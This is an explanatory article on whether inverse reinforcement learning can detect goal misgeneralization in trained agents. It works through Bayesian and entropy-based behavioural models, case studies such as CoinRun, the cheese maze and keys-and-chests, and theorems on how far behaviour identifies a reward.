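# Inverse Reinforcement Learning as a Test for Goal Misgeneralization

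## What are goal misgeneralization and inverse reinforcement learning?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it on. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a group of methods for inferring a goal, in the form of a reward function, from behaviour. In principle, researchers could detect goal misgeneralization by recording what an agent does, using IRL to infer a reward function from the record, and comparing that function with the one used in training. The reliability of this comparison depends on several choices, most of which already appear in the definitions.

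### Training an agent

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some *state* (for a video game, roughly everything on the screen) and takes an *action*, such as a jump or a step to the left. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities set by a *transition function*, and a *reward function* $R$ assigns a number to the step. The agent's *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, the sum of the rewards along the way, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

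$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The *training distribution* is the range of situations the agent meets while it learns, together with how often it meets each.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level.

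Here the *training reward*, the function the agent was trained to maximise, is 10 for touching the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this function the intended objective. "Get to the right-hand end" is a *proxy goal*, which earned high reward in training because it was correlated with the training reward, but that correlation can fail elsewhere. The *behavioural objective* is the reward that the agent's behaviour appears to maximise, whether or not it is the training reward.

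A proxy can also be a visual feature, such as color. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" are the same objective in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent has to pursue one objective or the other.

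A behavioural objective describes what a system does. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap arguably has one, the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The cap satisfies this objective perfectly, but the description is uninformative. They distinguish the behavioural objective from the *mesa-objective*, which a trained system represents internally and searches for ways to achieve. IRL uses only behaviour, so whatever it returns is a candidate for the behavioural objective, and the network may or may not contain anything like it.

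### Wrong goal, lost competence, wrong reward

An agent can also do badly in a new situation because it stops acting competently towards any goal. This is a *capability failure*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a 3D world, alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the bot skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe the reward. It scored well below zero, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

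The distinction between capability failures and goal misgeneralization also matters because the usual remedies differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world changes and a learned model of reward. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, it can also make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

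The two groups define goal misgeneralization slightly differently. For Langosco and colleagues, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it acts in a goal-directed way in the new environment but earns little training reward there. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. Their provisional test of capability is whether a little further tuning makes the agent do the task well. Suppose a coin agent runs to the end of the level because it never learned to jump backwards to a coin behind it. This would probably count as goal misgeneralization only under the first definition.

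Reward misspecification is a different fault, in which the designers write down the wrong reward function and the agent does something they dislike while scoring highly on it. In goal misgeneralization the agent scores poorly on the training reward in the new situation, so its return there usually distinguishes the two. An example from Shah and colleagues shows that goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is not at fault. In a small grid world, collecting an apple gives +1, colliding with a monster gives −1, and collecting a shield, which destroys monsters, gives nothing. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. In 200-step episodes, this agent often outlived the monsters and kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes with the same reward behaved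 almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

### Running the training backwards

Reinforcement learning produces a policy from an environment and a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with an environment and a policy, or a sample of the policy's behaviour, and looks for a reward that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard algorithmic form, which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

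More than one reward usually fits, so it makes sense to ask for a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treat each observed action as evidence. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the list of states and the actions taken in them. Then Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(R \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; P(\mathcal{D} \mid R)\,P(R), \qquad P(\mathcal{D} \mid R) = \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

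The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of a reward given the observed behaviour. $P(R)$ is the *prior*, the probability of that reward before any behaviour is observed. The prior also fixes the *hypothesis class*, the set of rewards the inference can return, since a reward with prior probability zero also has posterior probability zero, whatever the agent does. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone with no opinion about the reward, and for planning problems a prior under which most states have low reward and a few have high reward. The second would suit the coin example. The product on the right assumes that the policy does not change from step to step.

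The remaining term, $P(a \mid s, R)$, is the *behavioural model*, which gives the probability of each action under a given reward. The data do not supply this model, so it must be assumed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify three behavioural models that cover most of the literature. All three need some measure of how good an action is, usually the optimal Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

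The *optimal* model assumes that the agent only takes actions with the highest $Q^*$. If a single observed action is suboptimal under a reward, that reward has a likelihood of zero, and later evidence cannot raise it.

The *Boltzmann-rational* model allows mistakes, and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

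The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows its choices approach those predicted by the optimal model.

Suppose a level has the coin to the agent's left and the end of the level to its right, and the only candidate rewards are "coin" and "right-hand end", each with prior probability 0.5. This is a *distinguishing level*, one in which the training reward and a proxy goal call for different behaviour. Suppose also that a step towards the goal has value 1 and a step away from it has value 0, and that the agent steps right. With $\beta = 2$, the probability of that step is about 0.88 if the goal is the right-hand end and 0.12 if it is the coin, so the posterior for "right-hand end" rises from 0.5 to 0.88. A second step right raises it to 0.98. Under the optimal model, the posterior would reach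 1 after the first step, and with $\beta = 0$ it would stay at 0.5. It would also stay at 0.5 in an ordinary training level, at any $\beta$, because both rewards favour the same steps there.

The third model is *maximum causal entropy*. It assumes an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha\, H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big]$$

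Here $H$ is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$ and with $Q^*$ replaced by a "soft" Q-function:

$$Q_\alpha(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_\alpha(s',a')/\alpha\big)\Big]$$

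$Q^*$ is computed as if the agent will act perfectly from the next step on, whereas the soft version allows for its future randomness. Having more options also raises a state's soft value. A state with two equally good actions is worth $\alpha \log 2$ more than a state with only one action of that value. So if an agent prefers open ground to a corridor, this model may explain the preference without any extra reward, while the Boltzmann model may require a spurious one.

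Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same model another way. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$; for the coin agent, the features might be "touched the coin" and "reached the end". Many policies will produce each feature as often, on average, as the observed agent does. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, so that it assumes no more regularity than the data require. The Lagrange multipliers that enforce the matching are the reward weights $\theta$. The principle is still in use; *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to models of very large populations of agents.

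"Causal" means that each choice depends only on what the agent could know when it made it. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories instead also rewards randomness in the environment, so the model agent seeks out actions with uncertain, possibly risky, results. The two versions are equivalent when the environment is deterministic.

### When the reward is already known

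People mostly use IRL when they don't have a reward function. Good driving, for example, is easy to demonstrate but very hard to write down as a reward function, so engineers record human drivers, infer a reward from the recordings and train a machine on it. For this purpose, the inferred reward doesn't have to match the driver's real one, as long as it produces good driving.

In a test for goal misgeneralization, the reward is known and the aim is to find out which goal the agent learned from it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) defined the reward-result gap as the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward that "perfect" IRL would recover from its policy. Hubinger and colleagues then used perfect IRL to define the behavioural objective. Both definitions are idealisations, because perfect IRL is not an algorithm anyone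 can run, and the term leaves open which behavioural model it uses and how it chooses between rewards that fit equally well. The reward-result gap is also broader than goal misgeneralization. Leike and colleagues list sparse rewards, poor exploration and stalled training among its causes, so a half-trained agent has this gap too.

A trained agent is in some ways much easier to study with inverse reinforcement learning than a person. Its designers know the transition function and the discount factor, and they can run the policy from any state as often as they like. This knowledge matters because, as Skalse and Abate prove, even mild errors about the discount factor or the transition function can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. But the designers still have to guess the behavioural model, because a neural network after a finite amount of training need not be optimal, Boltzmann-rational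 or entropy-maximising.

The harder difficulty is interpreting a mismatch between the inferred reward and the true one. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method partly on simulated agents that had learned by reinforcement learning and whose policies were reasonably close to optimal. They measured the distance between the two rewards and counted it as inference error. In a test for goal misgeneralization, that distance could instead show that the agent learned the wrong goal. Telling these two explanations apart requires starting with agents that other evidence has shown to have the wrong goal, and seeing what rewards the method infers for them.

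Inference on the coin agent has three possible results. It can return the training reward, "get the coin", or the proxy, "get to the right-hand end". If the agent is in fact running for the end of the level, the first result is a miss and the second is correct. The inference can also return some other reward, such as one for touching walls, or a combination of small rewards that reproduces the recorded steps but matches no goal a person would recognise. This third result could mean that the agent has a goal nobody thought of, that it has no coherent goal, or that the behavioural model was wrong. If the posterior stays split between the coin and the right-hand end, the test is still inconclusive, and the agent has to be watched on other levels.

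## What did the coin, maze and key agents learn, and how do we know?

Langosco and colleagues trained four agents that can serve as test cases for any method of inferring a goal. The agents played games adapted from Procgen, a suite of simple arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. Each agent saw only the screen's pixels and trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The researchers then tested it on a kind of level absent from its training. The results were consistent across training runs with different random seeds, which set chance elements such as the network's initial weights.

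For each game, the researchers hypothesised a proxy goal that would explain the agent's behaviour. They proposed the right-hand end of the level for the coin agent, the upper right corner for one maze agent, yellow objects for another, and keys for an agent that had to open chests. They acknowledged that other goals might explain the same behaviour, and thought it enough to show that a plausible proxy existed. The goal label in each test case is therefore the researchers' hypothesis, and some of these labels have much better support than others.

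### The coin agent

An agent that runs to the end of a level will sometimes hit a moved coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would collect it. The real agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would. It may have been weakly attracted to the coin, so an inferred reward with a large weight on the right-hand end of the level and a small weight on the coin would not necessarily be a mistake.

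The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger percentages reduced it further. They did not test any percentages between 0 and 2%.

The 2% figure doesn't hold in other games. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the maze and key games as small grid worlds and varied the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals. With ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted until that share reached about 10%, both in the key game and in a maze where the cheese was usually in a corner. In a maze where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough. Small shares can fail because the mistake barely lowers the agent's return in training. If each level is worth at most 1 and 1%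 of levels distinguish the goals, an agent that follows the proxy and ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 in average return.

Moving the coin rules out "get the coin" as the agent's main goal but leaves at least two possible proxies. The agent might be trying to go right, or to reach the tall wall that the coin always sat beside during training. Both proxies predict the same behavior, because the wall stays at the right-hand end when the coin moves. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The earlier label, "get to the right-hand end", fits this result only if "end" means as far right as the agent can go.

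### Two proxies in one agent

The permeable wall also exposed a mismatch between two parts of the agent, the actor and the critic. The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, is an actor-critic method, which trains the two together. The *actor* is the policy and picks the actions. The *critic* estimates the return the agent can expect from the current state, and training uses these estimates to judge how good the actor's choices were. After training, the actor plays without the critic.

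Langosco and colleagues fed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also computed how sensitive the estimate was to each pixel, and found it at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin. This evidence is weaker because the sign of the effect was often hard to interpret. In a typical episode with a permeable end wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor continued through the wall.

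A single training run on a correct reward produced a critic that assigns high value to the wall and an actor that moves right. IRL infers goals from actions, so it should recover the actor's proxy. If a method returned "go to the wall" for this agent, it would match the critic but predict the wrong behaviour in the permeable-wall levels. Even a critic that had learned the training reward perfectly would not prove that the agent pursues that reward, because, as the researchers point out, an actor can diverge from a correct critic.

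### Cheese and corner

In the first maze game, the agent is a mouse that earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a square region around that corner and trained separate agents on regions of different sizes. Agents trained on larger regions found the cheese more often in ordinary mazes, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner is an imperfect proxy once the cheese can be a few squares away from it.

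In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) closely examined the maze agent that had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. They recorded its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside that region. Each maze had a *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner diverge. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In most of the others it went towards the corner, and in a few it went to neither.

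Its choices were partly predictable. A statistical model using three distances predicted them correctly 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was

- far from the corner in a straight line,
- many steps from the decision square, or
- far from the decision square in a straight line.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one it follows. An inference method that has to choose between "cheese" and "corner" therefore can't describe this agent correctly, and a weighted mixture of the two would do better. Even a mixture may not be enough, because the network also seems to respond to the straight-line distance to the cheese, ignoring walls, while an optimal agent with a discount factor should generally care about the number of steps instead. The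 evidence for this response is thin, since the two distances from the decision square to the cheese are strongly correlated and removing the straight-line one only lowered prediction accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%.

The evidence so far is behavioural. To get an answer that doesn't depend on any behavioural model, Mini and colleagues looked inside the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to positions in the maze. In eleven of them, the high values were at the cheese's location.

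They tested whether these eleven channels affect the agent's choices by overwriting them with values from a different maze. The swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of 32,768 numbers to a large positive value also often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, as though there were cheese there. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that the eleven channels are only part of the mechanism.

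In a further experiment, the researchers ran the network on a maze with and without a path to the extreme top right, and took the difference between the two sets of internal values. Adding this difference to the internal values in other runs made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it, surprisingly, didn't make it less likely. Subtracting the equivalent difference for cheese made the agent largely ignore the cheese, while adding it had no effect.

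An independent project on the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found signals closer to the final decision. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 was active when the cheese lay upwards, and channel 73 when it lay to the right. In mazes like the training ones, these signals almost always matched the cheese's direction. In other mazes they often pointed towards the corner, and the agent still followed them. When channel 73 was strongly active at a decision square in these other mazes, the agent went right 98% of the time, although the cheese was on the right only 33% of the time.

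Switching a signal off shows whether it causes the mistake. The project set the "up" channel to zero and ran the agent in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before the change, so part of its failure came from a signal that had been reliable in training.

These studies identify signals that drive the agent's actions, but they don't recover a reward function from the network. They are still useful for checking an inferred reward. For the 5 × 5 agent, an inferred reward that leaves out either the cheese or the corner is wrong. For the agents trained with the cheese in a 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 region, a reward based only on the corner may be correct, since Mini and colleagues found that these agents did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

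### The yellow line and the yellow gem

In the second maze game, the goal object was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on location to find it. At test time, Langosco and colleagues replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). They concluded that the agent generalised by colour rather than shape.

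Unlike in the other cases, the training reward doesn't settle what the agent should do here, because neither object is a yellow line. Whether choosing the gem counts as goal misgeneralization depends on whether the designer meant "lines" or "yellow things", so we can test IRL only on whether it identifies which feature the agent follows.

"Yellow" may also be the wrong description of that feature. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed a confound in the original test. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it, which made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems about a fifth of the time. So in some mazes, the agent may have gone for the gem because it was the only object it could see.

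The researchers built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, pure colours and objects that stayed visible. Training took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. The original result held up at first, with most of the first 100 agents strongly preferring the yellow gem to the red line. But when the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents went for the line instead. This change should have made no difference if the goal were simply "yellow".

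Their explanation is based on the agent's input, which is three separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to spot a yellow line in either the red grid or the green grid, and training doesn't favor either. An agent that relies on the red grid can see the yellow gem but will barely notice a green line, while one that relies on the green grid can see both. As this explanation predicts, when the researchers removed the background textures and had agents choose between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly.

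The explanation is incomplete. An agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for only about half of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had also learned something about shape.

These agents differed only in their random seed, so the correct label can differ between agents trained on the same game. Anyone who tests an inference method on a newly trained maze agent has to check what that agent does, because the published 89% was measured on different agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) widens the range of choices with mazes whose objects combine three colours with four shapes.

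### Keys and chests

The fourth game is a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by touching it and uses up one key to open a chest, and only opening chests earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. At test time Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, so at least half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and kept trying until the episode ended.

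The researchers describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. One reason they give is that keys provide more frequent feedback than chests and were correlated with high reward in training.

This label is the hardest of the four to turn into a reward function. An agent that cares only about chests also has to collect keys, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that it may sensibly pick up several at once if this helps it open later chests faster. They suggest modelling the proxy as a reward of $1-\eta$ for each key and $\eta$ for each chest, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The proxy then differs from the training reward mainly in how long a detour a key is worth.

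Detours also reduce the agent's return only slightly in this game. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 50-step detour lowers the value of every later chest by only about 5%. Under a Boltzmann-rational model with a low $\beta$, an agent whose only goal was to open chests could make such detours by mistake fairly often. A few detours are therefore weak evidence for a key-collecting goal. The agent's routine collection of keys it can never use is stronger evidence. The inventory episodes suggest another possible goal, which is to reach anything that looks like a key. A reward that counts only the keys the agent collects would miss this.

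### A policy that people can read

The networks in these experiments are too large to read directly. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained a policy that is itself a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The case study first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). Other methods fit a tree to imitate a trained neural network, so the tree may differ from the policy that was trained, but Marton trained the tree directly.

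The game was DistShift, a small grid room with lava in it. In training, the goal square was always in the top right and the lava never moved. Each node in the tree checks whether a particular object is at a particular place in the agent's 3 × 3 field of view. The agent solved the training room consistently by keeping an empty space on its left, which in this room amounts to following the wall, and by avoiding lava. The tree contains no goal of reaching the top right. Marton predicted from this that the agent would fail in other layouts, and it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Policies that people can't interpret failed in the same way. A tree retrained on random layouts solved them.

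Marton presents this as goal misgeneralization. Under the definitions used here, it looks more like a capability failure, because the agent got stuck instead of travelling competently to the wrong place. This makes it useful in a different way from the other cases, because if a method confidently returned "go to the top right" for this agent, we could use the tree to prove that the method had invented the goal.

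### The test cases

| Case | Training reward | Candidate proxies | Observation that separates them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun | Touching the coin | Move right; go to the end wall | With the coin moved, the agent mostly runs past it. With a permeable wall, it goes through in 114 of 114 cases, which favours "move right" |
| Maze, cheese always in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Go to the top-right corner | With the cheese elsewhere, the agent goes to the corner |
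| Maze, cheese within 5 × 5 squares of the corner | Reaching the cheese | Corner; a mixture of corner and cheese | The agent reaches the cheese in 71.4% of mazes with a decision square, and edits to the cheese channels redirect it |
| Maze, yellow line | Reaching the yellow line | Yellow objects; objects visible in the red or the green grid; lines | The agent picks a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, but in the simplified maze many agents pick a green line over the gem |
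| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Keys; a mixture of keys and chests; anything that looks like a key | With twice as many keys as chests, the agent collects them all before opening the last chest, and sometimes chases the inventory display |
| DistShift (tree policy) | Reaching the goal square | Go to the top right; follow the wall and avoid lava | With the goal or lava moved, the agent gets stuck, and the tree has rules only for the wall and the lava |

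## Can behaviour on the training levels reveal a proxy goal?

Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin before anyone could see that their agent was mostly not pursuing it. A proxy is *perfect* on the training levels if it leads to exactly the same behaviour there as the training reward. In that case, inverse reinforcement learning on recordings from those levels cannot distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that pursues the right-hand end, even with longer recordings or better algorithms.

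### A corridor with a coin at the end

For example, suppose an agent starts in cell 5 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10. We assume that it has a target cell, and that it steps towards this cell with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. (This is the Boltzmann-rational model with $\beta \approx 2.2$, if a step towards the target has value 1 and a step away has value 0.) The candidate goals are "coin" and "right end". In the training levels the coin is in cell 10.

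The agent takes five steps right. The probability of this is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ whether its goal is the coin or the right end. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1, so the posterior equals the prior. Episodes that include steps left are no more informative, because a step left has probability 0.1 under both goals. An observer who starts out thinking the coin is a thousand times likelier than the right end will therefore still think so after a thousand more episodes.

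If the coin is instead in cell 0 and the agent again takes five steps right, the probability of those steps is still 0.59 under "right end" but $0.1^5 = 0.00001$ under "coin". The ratio is $9^5$, or 59,049 to 1 in favour of "right end". This single episode turns prior odds of 1,000 to 1 for "coin" into posterior odds of about 59 to 1 against it.

The size of this swing depends on the assumed 0.9. If the agent stepped towards its target only 60% of the time, the same five steps would favour "right end" by about 8 to 1. The training levels would still give a tie, because any other number would also appear on both sides of the ratio and cancel.

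Moving the coin to cell 0 does not distinguish "move right" from "reach the wall", since both goals predict each of the five steps with probability 0.9. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. This amounts to adding cells beyond the wall, where each further step right is nine times as likely under "move right" as under "reach the wall".

### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour may not determine the reward. In their setting, the reward depends only on the state, and the agent behaves optimally. An *environment* consists of the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor, but not the reward.

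*Representational* ambiguity comes from the choice of units for a reward. Two rewards are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, and Amin and Singh prove that this happens exactly when the two become identical after shifting and rescaling. For example, subtracting 1 from the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states and dividing by 3 gives the equivalent rewards (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). No experiment can distinguish such rewards, and there is no need to distinguish them. Amin and Singh also count constant rewards as representational ambiguity. If every state has the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with anything an agent does.

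Shifting the reward by a constant does not change the optimal policy in an environment that goes on forever, but a CoinRun episode ends when the agent touches the coin. Adding 1 to the reward for every step before that would give the agent a reason to avoid the coin. With a discount factor of 0.999, avoiding it forever would be worth 1,000, compared with 10 for touching it.

*Experimental* ambiguity occurs when two rewards are not equivalent but the observed behaviour is optimal under both. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, the agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y is also slightly rewarding, so that the agent passes through y whenever this adds no steps. Its behaviour is the same in both cases. After moving the walls, the observer can see that the agent does value y. Another layout gives an idea of how much,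 because the agent goes to y instead of x if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

Amin and Singh also tested how well behaviour in a single maze identifies the reward. They used 10 × 10 grids in which one square had reward 10, five had reward 1 and the rest had 0. For each of 100 random mazes, they ran a standard IRL method with several settings of its preference for sparse rewards. Even with the best combination of maze and setting, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5.

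A perfect proxy is a case of experimental ambiguity, as Langosco and colleagues point out. In the corridor, a state has to include the positions of both the agent and the coin, because otherwise "touch the coin" would not be a function of the state. That gives 11 × 11 = 121 states. The "coin" reward is given in the 11 states where the two positions coincide, and the "right end" reward in the 11 states where the agent is in cell 10. One state is in both sets, so the two rewards differ in 20 states. But in training the coin never leaves cell 10, so the agent visits only 11 of the 121 states, and the two rewards agree on all 11.

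Mixtures of the two goals are just as ambiguous. Suppose the reward is $w_1$ for touching the coin plus $w_2$ for reaching the right end. These always happen together in the training levels, so behaviour there can depend only on the sum $w_1 + w_2$. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) fit equally well, and so do (100, −99), which describe an agent that seeks coins and avoids the right end. With the coin in cell 0, that agent would run in the opposite direction from an agent rewarded only for reaching the right end.

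### What the whole policy determines

The corridor has only a few candidate rewards. Skalse and Abate asked what stays ambiguous when every reward function is a candidate and the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including the exact probability of every action in every state. That is as much as unlimited data could provide. The reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. There are finitely many states and actions, the agent can reach every state, and the observer has the correct behavioural model, dynamics and discount factor. (What happens when the behavioural model is wrong is a separate question.)

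Two ways of altering a reward turn out to matter. In *potential shaping*, one picks any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and changes the reward to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent receives extra reward when it enters a state and loses the same amount, scaled up to offset discounting, when it leaves. Along any path the extra terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started, so they give no policy an advantage over another.

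In the corridor, let $\Phi$ be the agent's cell number, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A step right from cell 5 then adds 0.94 to the reward, and a step left subtracts 1.04. The step that ends the episode subtracts the number of the cell the agent leaves, which is 9 for an agent that reaches the coin in cell 10 from cell 9. The discounted total of these extra rewards is −5 on every route from cell 5, wherever the coin is. The reward seems to favour moving right, but an agent that maximises it will go left if the coin is on the left. So to identify the goal in an inferred reward, one has to work out what the reward would make an agent do, because the individual numbers can be misleading.

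*S′-redistribution* ($S'$ stands for the next state) changes how an action's reward varies with its outcome without changing the expected reward. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, we can add 3 to the reward for one outcome and subtract 3 from the reward for the other. Rewards for transitions that never happen can change by any amount.

Skalse and Abate use these to describe the ambiguity exactly:

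- If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, two rewards give the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution (Theorem 45).
- The same is true if the agent follows the maximum causal entropy model (Theorem 46).
- If the agent is optimal, and takes every optimal action with some probability, two rewards give the same behaviour if and only if they have the same optimal actions in every state (Theorem 47). This allows far more changes. One can choose an entirely new value for each state and adjust the rewards to fit, as long as the same actions stay on top.

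They also prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. The full policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy agent therefore determines the ranking of all policies in that environment. Except in trivially small environments, an optimal agent's policy determines only which policies are best, because a flawless agent doesn't show which mistakes would be worse than others. If the agent always breaks ties the same way, so that it takes only some of the optimal actions, even the set of best policies is uncertain.

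The result for noisy agents helps if the inferred reward will be reused in the same environment, but it doesn't help with the coin test. When the coin is always in cell 10, each policy earns the same return whether the reward is for the coin or for reaching the right end, so both rewards rank all policies identically. An inference method can therefore recover the correct ranking without identifying which goal the agent has.

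### When the dynamics or the discount change

The guarantee also fails outside the environment where the observer watched the agent. Skalse and Abate prove this for any behavioural model that is invariant to S′-redistribution, as all three standard models are. If the transition function changes at all, even slightly and in a single state, some rewards that the observed behaviour can't distinguish have different optimal policies under the new transition function (Theorem 52).

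Their example is a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to go right moves directly right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right. Another could give −1 for a move directly right and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, the two rewards have the same expected value for every action, so they lead to the same policy. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, it would go right under the first reward and left under the second.

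Theorem 53 uses a distance between rewards that is 0 if they rank all policies alike and at most 1, which is the distance between a reward and its negative. For every possible observed policy, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose distance under the new dynamics is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

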